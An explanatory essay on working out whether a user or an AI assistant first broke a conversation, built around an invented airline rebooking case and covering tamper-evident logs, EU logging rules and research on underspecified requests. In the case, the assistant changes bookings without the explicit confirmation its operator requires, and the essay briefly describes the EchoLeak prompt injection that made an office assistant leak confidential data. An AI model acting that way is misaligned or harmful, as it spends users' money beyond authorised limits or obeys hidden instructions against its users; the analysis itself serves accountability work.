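# Attributing a broken conversation to the user or to the AI

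## What it means to say who broke a conversation

When a long conversation between a person and an AI assistant goes wrong, someone may have to work out from the stored record which of them first departed from what was expected. This is harder than marking a single bad answer, because each message builds on earlier ones and an early mistake can go unnoticed for a while. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives an example. An assistant asks what departure time works, the user answers "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant thinks the user wants to leave before six. Every flight it then proposes will be wrong, even if it handles everything else well. The user notices only when the assistant proposes a flight, and the user's rejection alone doesn't show which earlier step went wrong.

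Engineers have sorted failures like this for years, though at first they mostly left the user out. In *FPI*, Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022) describe how Amazon's Alexa researchers had annotators label failed requests to a commercial voice assistant with one of five errors, ranging from the device waking up when nobody had called it to a wrong action at the end of processing. Where several stages had failed, the annotators marked the earliest as the root cause. All five errors are the machine's, which makes sense if the aim is to find the component that needs repair. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) later read through failed conversations with a retail assistant and attributed each failure to the agent, the user, both or something else.

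### The parts of a conversation

A turn is one contribution by one party, and the turns of a conversation are numbered in order. The assistant is the AI system that answers. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks where it came from. Some of these messages come from the user and the assistant, and others come from parties that the user never meets.

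Two companies are usually responsible for an assistant. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, makes and serves the underlying model. The operator is the business that deploys the assistant, such as an airline. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer", so both terms appear in real records. The operator normally writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the assistant receives in every conversation before the user's first message. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists a badly written system prompt among the design faults that can predispose an assistant to fail, so the operator can contribute to a breakdown without sending any messages in the conversation.

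Users often cannot read these instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to assume they can't unless the context indicates otherwise. It seems unfair to blame a user for breaking a rule that nobody showed them.

Assistants that can act as well as talk are usually called agents. An agent acts through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a booking system. It sends the program a request (a tool call), and the program returns an answer (a tool result). Both become part of the conversation, though the user often can't see them. The trace is the stored record of the messages, tool calls, tool results, and the settings under which the system produced them, so it contains much more than the customer's screenshot.

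The expected course is the set of conversations that the applicable rules and norms allow. It is a set because a customer and an assistant can reach a sensible booking in many ways. A departure is a turn that the expected course does not allow, or a failure to take a turn that it requires. The first departure is the earliest one in the trace, whether or not it did any harm. These definitions depend on which rules and norms apply, and that can be hard to decide even in a fairly ordinary case.

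### An invented case: the $155 rebooking

This invented case is modelled on an experiment by Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, in which simulated airline customers push back when an assistant asks them to confirm a change. In our case, the airline's system prompt requires the assistant to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before changing any booking. This rule comes from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents.

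At T1, the first turn, the customer asks the assistant to move a Friday flight to Saturday for under $100, but gives no time of day. At T2 the assistant offers a 9 a.m. Saturday flight for $80 more and asks for a yes. At T3 the customer tells the assistant to just do it and stop asking. At T4 the assistant calls the booking tool and moves the customer to the 9 a.m. flight. At T5 the customer writes that they meant the evening flight and asks for a change. At T6 the assistant rebooks again for another $75, this time without first describing the change or getting a yes. At T7 the customer disputes the total of $155.

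Nobody here is malicious or does anything very strange. Each charge is under the customer's $100 limit, but the two together exceed it.

### Three questions that blame runs together

"Whose fault was it?" can mean at least three things: who departed first, whose departure caused the failure, or who should answer for it.

The party that departed first may have done no damage. If the customer had been content with the 9 a.m. flight, the missing yes at T4 would have broken the airline's rule without harming anyone. The departure that caused the failure may come later. If a summary at T6 giving the new total of $155 would have made the customer stop, leaving it out caused the failure. The party that should answer for the failure may have sent no message, as with an airline that gave its assistant a booking tool that works without a recorded yes.

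Harmless departures are common enough that the Alexa annotators had a category for them. Khaziev and colleagues give an example in which the speech recogniser drops a word from a request to open the garage door, and the door opens anyway. They treat such an error as non-fatal.

People tend to merge the questions of who broke a rule and who caused the harm. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrators may take the pens. Professors may not, but they do. One morning a professor and an administrator each take one, and later that day the receptionist has no pen for an important message. Either could have prevented the shortage by leaving a pen. Knobe and Fraser asked people how far they agreed that one of the two had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The professor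 averaged 2.2 and the administrator −1.2. Each participant rated only one of the two, so the gap does not come from having to choose between them.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the administrator. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, but kept both people's actions the same, the scores moved to 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the administrator.

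This is not clearly a mistake. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish how outcomes depend on events (no pens are left if both people take one), which they regard as objective, from singling out one event as "the" cause, which they think norms may legitimately shape. They cite a proposal by Hitchcock and Knobe that we single out causes to find something worth correcting. That seems roughly right about what an airline would want from the rebooking case. But singling out a cause is a poor way to start an investigation, because someone who already thinks that the customer was rude at T3, or that the assistant was reckless at T4, is likely to call that turn the cause before comparing what would have happened without it.

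Halpern and Hitchcock also point out a limit that affects which rules are useful here. If the rule were "don't cause problems", nobody could tell whether a person had broken it without first deciding what caused the problem. The airline's confirmation rule avoids this defect because one can check T4 against it without knowing how the conversation ends.

Deciding who should answer for a broken conversation is separate from explaining why it broke. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives preventing future incidents as the main goal of incident analysis, and describes studying a single incident as reconstructing what happened and why. An investigator can do this without deciding who refunds the $155, which depends on contracts and law as well as on the conversation. There may also be no single culprit. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation,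 and treat an incident as a chain of causes running from design choices through circumstances to the agent's own errors.

### Four candidates for the first wrong turn

Even the narrowest of these questions, who departed first, has four defensible answers in the rebooking case.

The customer's request at T1 gave a day and a price limit but no time, and T5 suggests that the time mattered. Ezell and colleagues list an unclear user intention among the contextual factors behind incidents, and an agent's misunderstanding of a request among its cognitive errors. An analyst could therefore reasonably record the missing time as a contextual factor at T1, a mistake at T2, or both. But a contributing circumstance at T1 is a departure only if customers owe the assistant a complete request, and I doubt that many airlines would want to defend that norm. Morosini and colleagues assume instead that users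 rarely state all their constraints at the outset and that the assistant has to draw them out.

On that view the first wrong turn is T2, where the assistant picked a morning flight without asking about the time. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity. "Saturday" leaves a whole day open, but it is unclear whether that counts as genuine ambiguity. OpenAI wants its models to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions, but also to seek confirmation before costly actions when the user may have made a mistake. In its example of good conduct, which involves a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4000, and asks whether to go ahead. T2 looks a lot like that example, because the assistant showed the customer the time and price before booking anything.

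T2 looks worse if the assistant had silently decided that the customer wanted a morning flight and stopped considering the others. Morosini and colleagues study this kind of error, in which the assistant adds a constraint that rules out what the user actually wants. Merely proposing one Saturday flight out of several adds no such constraint, and the visible messages are compatible with either explanation. T5 is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Morosini and colleagues assume that the user's wish stays fixed, and they acknowledge that a rejected proposal may instead reflect a change of preference. The customer may have meant the evening flight all along, or may have reconsidered getting up for a 9 a.m. departure.

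The case against T3 depends on reading the confirmation rule as a pattern for both sides, in which the assistant describes a change and asks, and the customer answers yes or no. On that reading, "Just do it and stop asking" is neither a yes nor a no. The customer didn't need to see the system prompt to know that the assistant wanted a yes, because the assistant had asked for one in T2. But the rule as worded binds only the assistant, and the customer never agreed to follow a script. Many people would also hear T3 as grudging consent to the offer, though Sikaroudi treats the same words as pushback rather than a yes. If T3 was consent in the ordinary sense, it didn't depart from the pattern.

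That leaves T4, the first wrong turn under the letter of the airline's policy. The assistant changed the booking without the explicit yes it needed. If it runs on an OpenAI model, the customer could not lift the confirmation rule by telling it to stop asking, because OpenAI ranks the operator's instructions above the user's. In the assistant's defense, it had described the flight, the already annoyed customer had told it to proceed, and asking again would have annoyed them further. OpenAI also warns that repeated confirmation of trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically. Whether $80 is trivial is debatable, but OpenAI lists ticket purchases among the side effects that an assistant should keep under control.

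The standards also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, so anyone who judges a conversation by that document needs the version that applied when the conversation took place.

T4's standard was written down before the conversation began. That is a reason to take T4 seriously, but it does not prove that the written policy is the only standard that counts. The four readings cover the same seven turns and differ on what each side owed the other. Rereading the turns more closely will not settle that difference, so the choice among the readings stays open for now.

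The work therefore begins with the record, because there is little point in arguing over T3 if the airline and the customer hold different versions of it. Next comes a statement of what each side was supposed to do, preferably from someone who has not yet decided who was at fault. A person or a program needs both before looking for the earliest turn that broke those rules. Tools, operators and other agents complicate that search, since a trace can show that somebody broke a rule without showing who. After finding the turn, an investigator can test whether it mattered by changing it and rerunning the conversation from there. Conversations that go wrong gradually need separate treatment, because they may contain no single bad turn to change. How much to trust any of these findings depends on how often people and models assign fault correctly. Decisions about training, oversight and legal liability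 come after that, along with the disputes that no trace can settle.

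## Securing a record that both sides can trust

Suppose the airline's copy of T3 reads "Yes, just do it", while the customer's screenshot reads "Just do it and stop asking". If the airline's copy is genuine, the customer gave the yes that the policy requires and the assistant broke no rule at T4, but if the screenshot is genuine, the assistant changed a booking without permission. The wording alone doesn't show which copy is genuine.

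### What to collect

Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary information into three groups: activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. They want the logs to cover both the model and its scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its requests to tools and delivers its replies to the user. Scaffolding can drop or change something along the way, so a log of the model's output may not show what the user read.

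The table applies their lists to the rebooking case, with one addition, the edited and regenerated turns.

| What to secure | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact messages in order, with timestamps | What each side had seen when it acted. Did the booking call at T4 go out before or after the customer's reply at T3? |
| System prompt and operator policy, as they stood that day | Which rules the assistant had received. Was the confirmation rule among them? |
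| Tool calls, results and errors, and the state of the booking before and after | Whether the assistant erred or a tool returned bad data. Did the search before T2 return any evening flights? |
| Stored memory and other personal data available to the assistant or its tools | Whether earlier sessions shaped this one. Had the customer always picked morning flights? |
| Edited and regenerated turns | Which version each reply answered. Did the customer reword T1 after reading T2? |
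| Reasoning trace, if the model writes one | How the assistant arrived at an action. Did it rule out evening flights before writing T2? |
| Model version, change log and sampling settings | Whether a recent update introduced the fault, and how to rerun the conversation |
| What the screen showed | What the user could have known. Did the $80 appear in full on a phone? |

Many chat products let a user rewrite an earlier message or ask for a new answer, which splits the conversation into branches. If the record keeps only the last branch, either side can present a tidy exchange that never took place in that order.

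A language model chooses each next piece of text partly by chance. The temperature controls how far it departs from the most likely choice, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws. If the record omits these sampling settings, a rerun can differ from the original just because the temperature or the random draws were different.

A reasoning trace is the text some models write while working towards an answer. It could help show whether the assistant ruled out evening flights at T2 without saying so. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the processing that produced the answer, so it is evidence about the assistant's decision but not proof.

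Their EchoLeak example shows how missing logs can make a fault hard to identify. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the attack but left out the detailed logs. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the advisories alone whether the assistant had confused the hidden commands with the user's own, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs.

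### How much a fuller record helps

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a complete trace helps in attributing a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, whose components divided up tasks such as researching a question or fixing a software bug. Experts labelled each run with the component responsible and the decisive step, meaning the point at which failure became inevitable. This may come well after the first mistake if a later component had the job of catching it. A language model then tried to reproduce the experts' labels from more and less complete versions of the same traces.

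| What the model could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (task instruction, configuration, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each component | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Giving the model the full trace instead of only the outputs improved its naming of components by 22% and of steps by 76%, in relative terms. When the model could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step 33% of the time.

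According to Chen and colleagues, the gap exists because an output log preserves the order of events but not the information each component had when it acted, so an investigator can't separate bad reasoning from bad information. In the rebooking case, the assistant's message at T2 would look the same whether the flight search had returned twelve Saturday flights or only the 9 a.m. one. The researchers also reviewed 184 failures in an older collection that held only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably assign the failure.

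Thirty percent is still a poor score, though far better than guessing. *ReCast* (2026), a later attribution study that uses 175 of the runs, counts an average of 25 candidate steps in each. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where the model identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

The absolute scores are probably out of date, since Chen and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A newer model would get more out of the same trace, but it couldn't recover a search result that nobody stored. Two features of the experiment carry over less well to a customer dispute. The model usually had the correct answer to the original task, and without it the score for steps fell to 26%. Every candidate for blame was also a component of the AI system, so the size of the gain may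 be different when the choice is between the system and a human user.

### Both copies come from interested parties

The provider or operator usually holds the fullest record of a disputed chat, and may also be the party at fault. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find its own logs. The user can't check those logs. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

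The user's evidence is no better. Anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a screenshot.

Many model services keep no memory between requests, so the client software resends the whole conversation each time, including the assistant's earlier replies. That software can insert a reply that the assistant never gave, and the model will usually carry on from it. The provider's log of that request would then be genuine but still contain a false assistant turn. To catch this, an investigator has to match each assistant message in the history with the earlier request that generated it.

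*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes marking text as it is generated, so that an investigator can recover which agent wrote a passage even when the logs are sparse. This might expose an invented assistant reply, but it wouldn't help with T3, which a human typed, or with a deleted message.

### A three-message hash chain

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Changing the text almost always changes the number. In a hash chain, the number for each message is computed from that message and the number before it, so each number depends on the whole conversation up to that point.

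In a toy version, each message's link is the last two digits of the sum of its letter count, its turn number and seven times the previous link. Suppose the link after T1 is 50, and the airline then changes T3 in its own records.

| Turn | Original text | Original link | Link after T3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | The 9 a.m. flight costs $80 more. Yes or no? (27 letters) | 350 + 27 + 2 = 379 → 79 | 79 |
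| T3 | Just do it and stop asking (21 letters) | 553 + 21 + 3 = 577 → 77 | "Yes, just do it" (11 letters): 553 + 11 + 3 = 567 → 67 |
| T4 | Change booking to the 9 a.m. flight (26 letters) | 539 + 26 + 4 = 569 → 69 | 469 + 26 + 4 = 499 → 99 |

T4 itself hasn't changed, but its link is now 99 instead of 69. Anyone who wrote down 69 at the time can tell that the airline has altered something at or before T4, even if they kept none of the messages.

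The toy version doesn't detect every change. "Yes, do that and book it now" also has 21 letters, so the airline could substitute that sentence without changing any link. Real hash functions produce far longer numbers, and cryptographers design them so that nobody can find such a substitute in practice.

A bigger weakness, which better mathematics doesn't remove, is that an airline holding the only copy of the chain can change T3, recalculate every later link, and present a record that is consistent with itself. The chain protects the customer only if someone else already holds the number 69, along with proof that it came from the airline.

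### Signatures, receipts and witnesses

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers under different owners. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by the same researchers, explains that each administrator in such a network sees only the local part and may have business reasons not to share it. PeerReview gives two guarantees. If a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct one, the others eventually either prove that a computer involved is faulty or keep suspecting it. And nobody can ever prove a fault against a computer that followed the protocol.

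Each log entry has a sequence number *s*, a type *t* such as "sent" or "received", and some content *c*. The link for entry *k* is

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each party also has a private key, with which only that party can sign, and a public key, with which anyone can check the signature. A party's signature on *s*ₖ and *h*ₖ commits it to that entry and to everything before it.

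For T3, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The customer's app logs T3 as sent and calculates the new link. It sends the message with the previous link and a signature on the new one.
2. The airline's server calculates the same link for itself and checks the signature. If the two don't match, it discards the message.
3. The server logs T3 as received and returns a receipt, which carries a signature on its own newest link.
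4. The app checks the receipt and keeps it.

The airline can no longer replace T3 with "Yes, just do it", because the customer holds the airline's signature on a log that contains the original wording. The customer also can't deny T3 or send the investigator a more polite version. An honest airline has its own reason to want the scheme, because the receipts would show that a screenshot was forged.

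A dishonest airline might still keep two logs, each consistent with itself, and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. PeerReview addresses this with witnesses, other computers that collect a party's signed links and regularly request the log entries between them. If the links do not all lie on one chain, the witnesses have proof of tampering. The guarantee holds only if the party or at least one of its witnesses is honest. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that clients can act as witnesses for a server they depend on. In a dispute between one customer and one airline, though, each party's only witness would be its opponent. The opponent's receipts would still be good evidence, but an outside body that held copies of the signed links would guard better against double logs.

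Witnesses also audit the log by feeding the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software and comparing its outputs with those in the log. This works only if the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so the researchers handle ordinary randomness by logging the seed. Language models are harder to audit this way because a witness would need a copy of the model, and small numerical differences between machines can change the text even with the same seed. The secure log doesn't depend on this kind of audit, though. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that auditors could instead check it against a written specification, or a court could inspect it. That is enough for T4, because the confirmation rule depends only on whether a yes came before the booking call.

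Some facts can't be proved from the record. If the airline's server stops answering, a witness can suspect a fault but can't prove one, because a slow network looks the same from outside. A log also can't show whether information entering the system from the world is true. The researchers give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Likewise, a valid signature establishes who sent a message, but not who was to blame for it. Signed messages could prove that the customer typed "Saturday" and gave no time, but not which flight the customer had in mind.

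The overhead seems modest. Signing added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request in the 2007 tests, which a customer already waiting seconds for a reply wouldn't notice. Witnesses added more, and with five per computer, average traffic in an email system rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. The harder problem is probably that few companies have a reason to create evidence against themselves. Insurers could give them one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and an operator with poor logs would struggle to produce that report.

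### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the businesses that use it monitor how it operates. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for "deployers", the Act's word for operators.

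These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces the official text of an amending regulation that postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

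Even then, the logging duty in Article 12 would probably not cover the rebooking assistant, since changing airline tickets doesn't obviously fit any high-risk category. The duty also requires little that would help assign fault. Article 12 requires a record of events, but not exact messages, protection against tampering or a copy for the user. It sets a minimum list of what to record only for remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore comply with a log that leaves the wording of T3 in dispute.

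The amending regulation also gives the EU's AI Office a more direct power to order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. It could apply to a model developer's own chatbot, but generally not to an airline's assistant built on another company's model.

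### The privacy objection

People tell assistants about their health, their debts and their families. A long-lived archive of those conversations attracts thieves and tempts its owner to find new uses for it, and a court may order its disclosure. EU law supports this objection to long retention. Article 19 lets data protection law override the six-month minimum, and the 2026 amendments confirm that data protection law still applies.

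Short retention can also harm people. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A traveller who first notices the $155 on a card statement five weeks later could find that the provider's record is gone. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because evidence of a fault can surface late.

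Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation, and a longer period from the start for riskier work, such as making purchases with a user's account. The rebooking assistant spends customers' money, so the longer period seems appropriate. Incident reports could use redacted logs, and only investigators could see the complete version.

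PeerReview's formula uses the hash of the content, H(*c*), so a witness can check the hash chain without reading the messages. The airline could therefore delete the text of a chat after a month and keep the signed links for years. A customer who had saved the conversation could still prove that the copy was genuine. The airline would have to mix a secret random number into each message before hashing it and give the customer that number. Otherwise, anyone who held the hash of a short reply could guess the reply by hashing a word such as "yes" and checking whether it matched.

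This doesn't work for the parts of the trace that the customer never had, such as the system prompt and the tool results. A system prompt normally contains nothing personal, so an airline can keep every version for years without harming anyone's privacy. Tool results are harder to keep because they hold names, itineraries and payments, but they are the only way to find out whether the assistant had an evening flight to offer at T2.

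## Stating what each side was supposed to do

The airline and the customer can agree on every word of T4 and still disagree about whether it was wrong. The assistant changed the booking without the customer's yes, which broke a rule if one required it and was otherwise just quick service. The trace alone can't settle this because, apart from the system prompt, it contains none of the rules that might apply. An investigator has to find those elsewhere.

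### Where the rules can come from

The operator's policy is the most exact candidate. The airline's confirmation rule covers T4 directly, but it provides no standard for the customer's turns.

The provider's published rules cover more situations but are less exact. OpenAI (2025) says the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This does not settle what the assistant should have done at T2. OpenAI also describes most of its *Model Spec* as guidelines that operators and users can override, and the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists asking clarifying questions among the guidelines in an earlier version. So the customer's "stop asking" at T3 arguably overrode OpenAI's default of asking about unclear details, but the airline's confirmation rule, which ranks higher, still applied.

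Terms of use may be the only document the customer has formally accepted. In a passage reproduced on Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* page, OpenAI points to its usage policies for how it expects people to use its products. Policies like these mostly list prohibited uses, such as fraud and harassment. They would matter if the customer had tried to trick the assistant into giving them a free flight, but they don't require anyone to give a departure time.

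Tests of AI agents add a fourth source, the task sheet. Unlike a real customer, a simulated user receives written instructions describing its goal and the facts it knows, so a researcher can check the user's turns against them.

### What people expect of each other in conversation

That leaves ordinary norms of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation assume each other to be cooperative, which means saying what is needed at that point and giving enough information but not too much. By this standard, T1 falls short if the time of day mattered. Grice's account also supports the assistant's case because listeners draw conclusions from what a cooperative speaker leaves out. Someone who names a day and a price limit but no time seems to mean that any time will do.

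In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan put less weight on the single message and describe understanding as joint work, which continues until both parties have reason to think they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. Moving a flight for $80 calls for more of this work than small talk does. The assistant made a decent attempt at T2 by showing the customer how it had interpreted "Saturday", and the customer could have objected to 9 a.m. at T3.

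Misunderstandings are also normal. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks found in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that speakers mostly correct themselves, while listeners who notice a problem tend to prompt a correction instead of supplying one. At T5 the customer corrects themselves by writing that they meant the evening flight. Between two friends planning a trip, this would have taken a few seconds, but here the assistant had already moved the booking. People forgive a vague request because it is usually easy to fix later, which is no longer true once a tool starts spending money.

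These norms are vague, and nobody signed them. But they are the only candidate that asks something of both sides in an ordinary chat.

### Only one side has a rulebook

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is 20,000 words long, according to Lawfare, and the operator adds its own policy. The customer has only a list of prohibited uses and has probably never read it. An investigator who counts only breaches of written rules will almost always find that the assistant departed first, because nobody wrote a rule that an ordinary customer could break. That finding may be right, since the companies chose to deploy the system, but this method would produce it however badly the customer behaved. An airline could also shift the blame toward customers by adding a line to its terms that requires them to state all their preferences at the start.

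A second difference is that an investigator can compare the assistant's actions with its written instructions, but has only the customer's word for the customer's goal.

### A written standard for users

The most detailed standard for users comes from work on simulated users. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for styles of customer behaviour that make agents fail. A simulated customer can easily make an agent fail by insisting on the wrong item, but that failure reveals nothing about the agent. The researchers therefore wrote instructions telling a judge model how to distinguish difficult customers from customers who had spoiled the test.

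The judge examines only the customer, and only the task sheet binds the customer. Company policy binds the agent. The judge should flag four kinds of behaviour:

- The customer actively contradicts the task. The sheet lists two items to exchange, and the customer says that the lamp is the only one.
- The customer asserts a false detail that matters. The sheet specifies a 65-inch television, and the customer keeps insisting on the 55-inch one.
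- The customer leaves while the agent is in the middle of an action that it promised to carry out.
- The customer breaks the conversation itself, for instance by mentioning the script or speaking for the agent.

A customer who forgets to mention the second item has not departed from the sheet, because people forget things. Being vague, suspicious or terse, or using the wrong terminology, is not a departure either. A customer who accepts an outcome they were supposed to reject has departed from the sheet only if the agent had already disclosed the unwelcome detail, so approving a change before hearing its price is not a departure.

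This standard is sensible, but it needs changes before anyone uses it in a real dispute. The task sheet has to be replaced, and the obvious substitute is what the customer has already said, so a departure would mean contradicting requirements they stated earlier. The standard must also allow real customers to change their minds, which simulated customers aren't allowed to do.

Second, the instructions tell the judge to flag only behaviour that plausibly affected the outcome. An investigator looking for the first departure should find it before considering whether it affected the outcome.

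The third change requires the judge to leave doubtful cases unflagged, on the grounds that a false alarm is far worse than a miss. This suits researchers who want to avoid discarding valid conversations. In a dispute over $155, though, the airline loses as much if the customer is wrongly cleared as the customer loses if wrongly blamed.

### Five standards applied to four turns

For the task-sheet row, suppose that the customer is simulated and the sheet reads "You need a Saturday evening flight for under $100".

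| Standard | T1: gives no time | T2: offers 9 a.m. | T3: "Just do it and stop asking" | T4: books without a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's policy | No rule for customers | Complies | No rule for customers | Departure |
| Provider's rules | No rule for customers | Arguable, if the missing time was a real ambiguity | No rule for customers | Departure, because the operator's rule applies |
| Terms of use | Complies | No rule for the assistant | Complies | No rule for the assistant |
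| Task sheet, under the standard of Xie and colleagues | Complies (omission) | Not judged | Probably a departure | Not judged |
| Norms of conversation | Slightly too little information | Complies | Careless, if the customer wanted the evening | Defensible, since the customer said to go ahead |

Depending on the row, the first departure falls at T1, T2, T3 or T4, or there is none.

The task-sheet row is the most surprising. The assistant had disclosed the 9 a.m. departure at T2, so by saying "Just do it" the user accepts an outcome that the sheet rules out. I say "probably" because a cautious judge might treat T3 as an annoyed customer skimming the message. The same words at T3 would have been fine if the sheet had required only a Saturday flight, so the verdict depends on an instruction that wouldn't appear in an airline's logs.

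### When the request leaves something out

T1 is an incomplete request, which is the hardest case. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine what the user wants done. "Saturday" is complete if the airline has one Saturday flight, but not if it has twelve. The assistant can look up the number of flights, but the customer may not know it when writing T1.

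Incomplete requests are common. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a report. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final question included information missing from the first, most often a limit such as a time period or a place. The rate across all questions is probably lower, because the sample includes only questions that users chose to reword. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people often omit what seems obvious to them, which makes the omission hard for them to notice.

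### Does the model get lost, or do the two sides misunderstand each other?

The best-known experiment on incomplete requests dates from 2025. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the published version, took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Their 2025 preprint gives this example:

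1. How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He's trying to get to 60 total.
5. The problem is that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the natural answer is three hours. The fifth changes the answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour. An assistant that has already answered "three hours" now has to abandon that answer.

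Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. To see why, they ran each instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile score, which they call aptitude, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability, rose by 112%. So the models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. The researchers blame the models for answering too early, making assumptions about missing details, and then relying on their own earlier answers.

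Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree. They argue that an early guess is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness, and that the real problem is a gap between what users express and what models take them to mean. Their argument starts from a formula:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

Here *C* is the conversation so far, *R* is a response, and the sum runs over every intention *I* that the user might have. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is its ability to infer the intention from the conversation.

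Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant books the right flight 95% of the time when it knows which one the customer wants, but gives "evening" only a 40% chance. A customer who wants the evening flight then gets it 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of the time. Perfect execution would raise that to only 40%. Liu and colleagues conclude that bigger models and better training can't close the gap alone, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

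That describes T2 well. No model could have known from T1 that the customer wanted the evening. But it doesn't explain the failures that Laban and colleagues measured, because the user had revealed everything by the last turn of each conversation. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the information was sufficient and the models used it badly when it arrived in stages.

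The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose supports the same conclusion. They add a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90% to 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces, and the mediator raised it to 72.6%, which it couldn't have done if the information had been missing. The mediator works from a short list of rules learned from earlier examples. One of the published rules is to collect the facts that the user gave and ignore the AI's responses. This corrects the fault that Laban and colleagues describe, a model's reliance on its own earlier answers.

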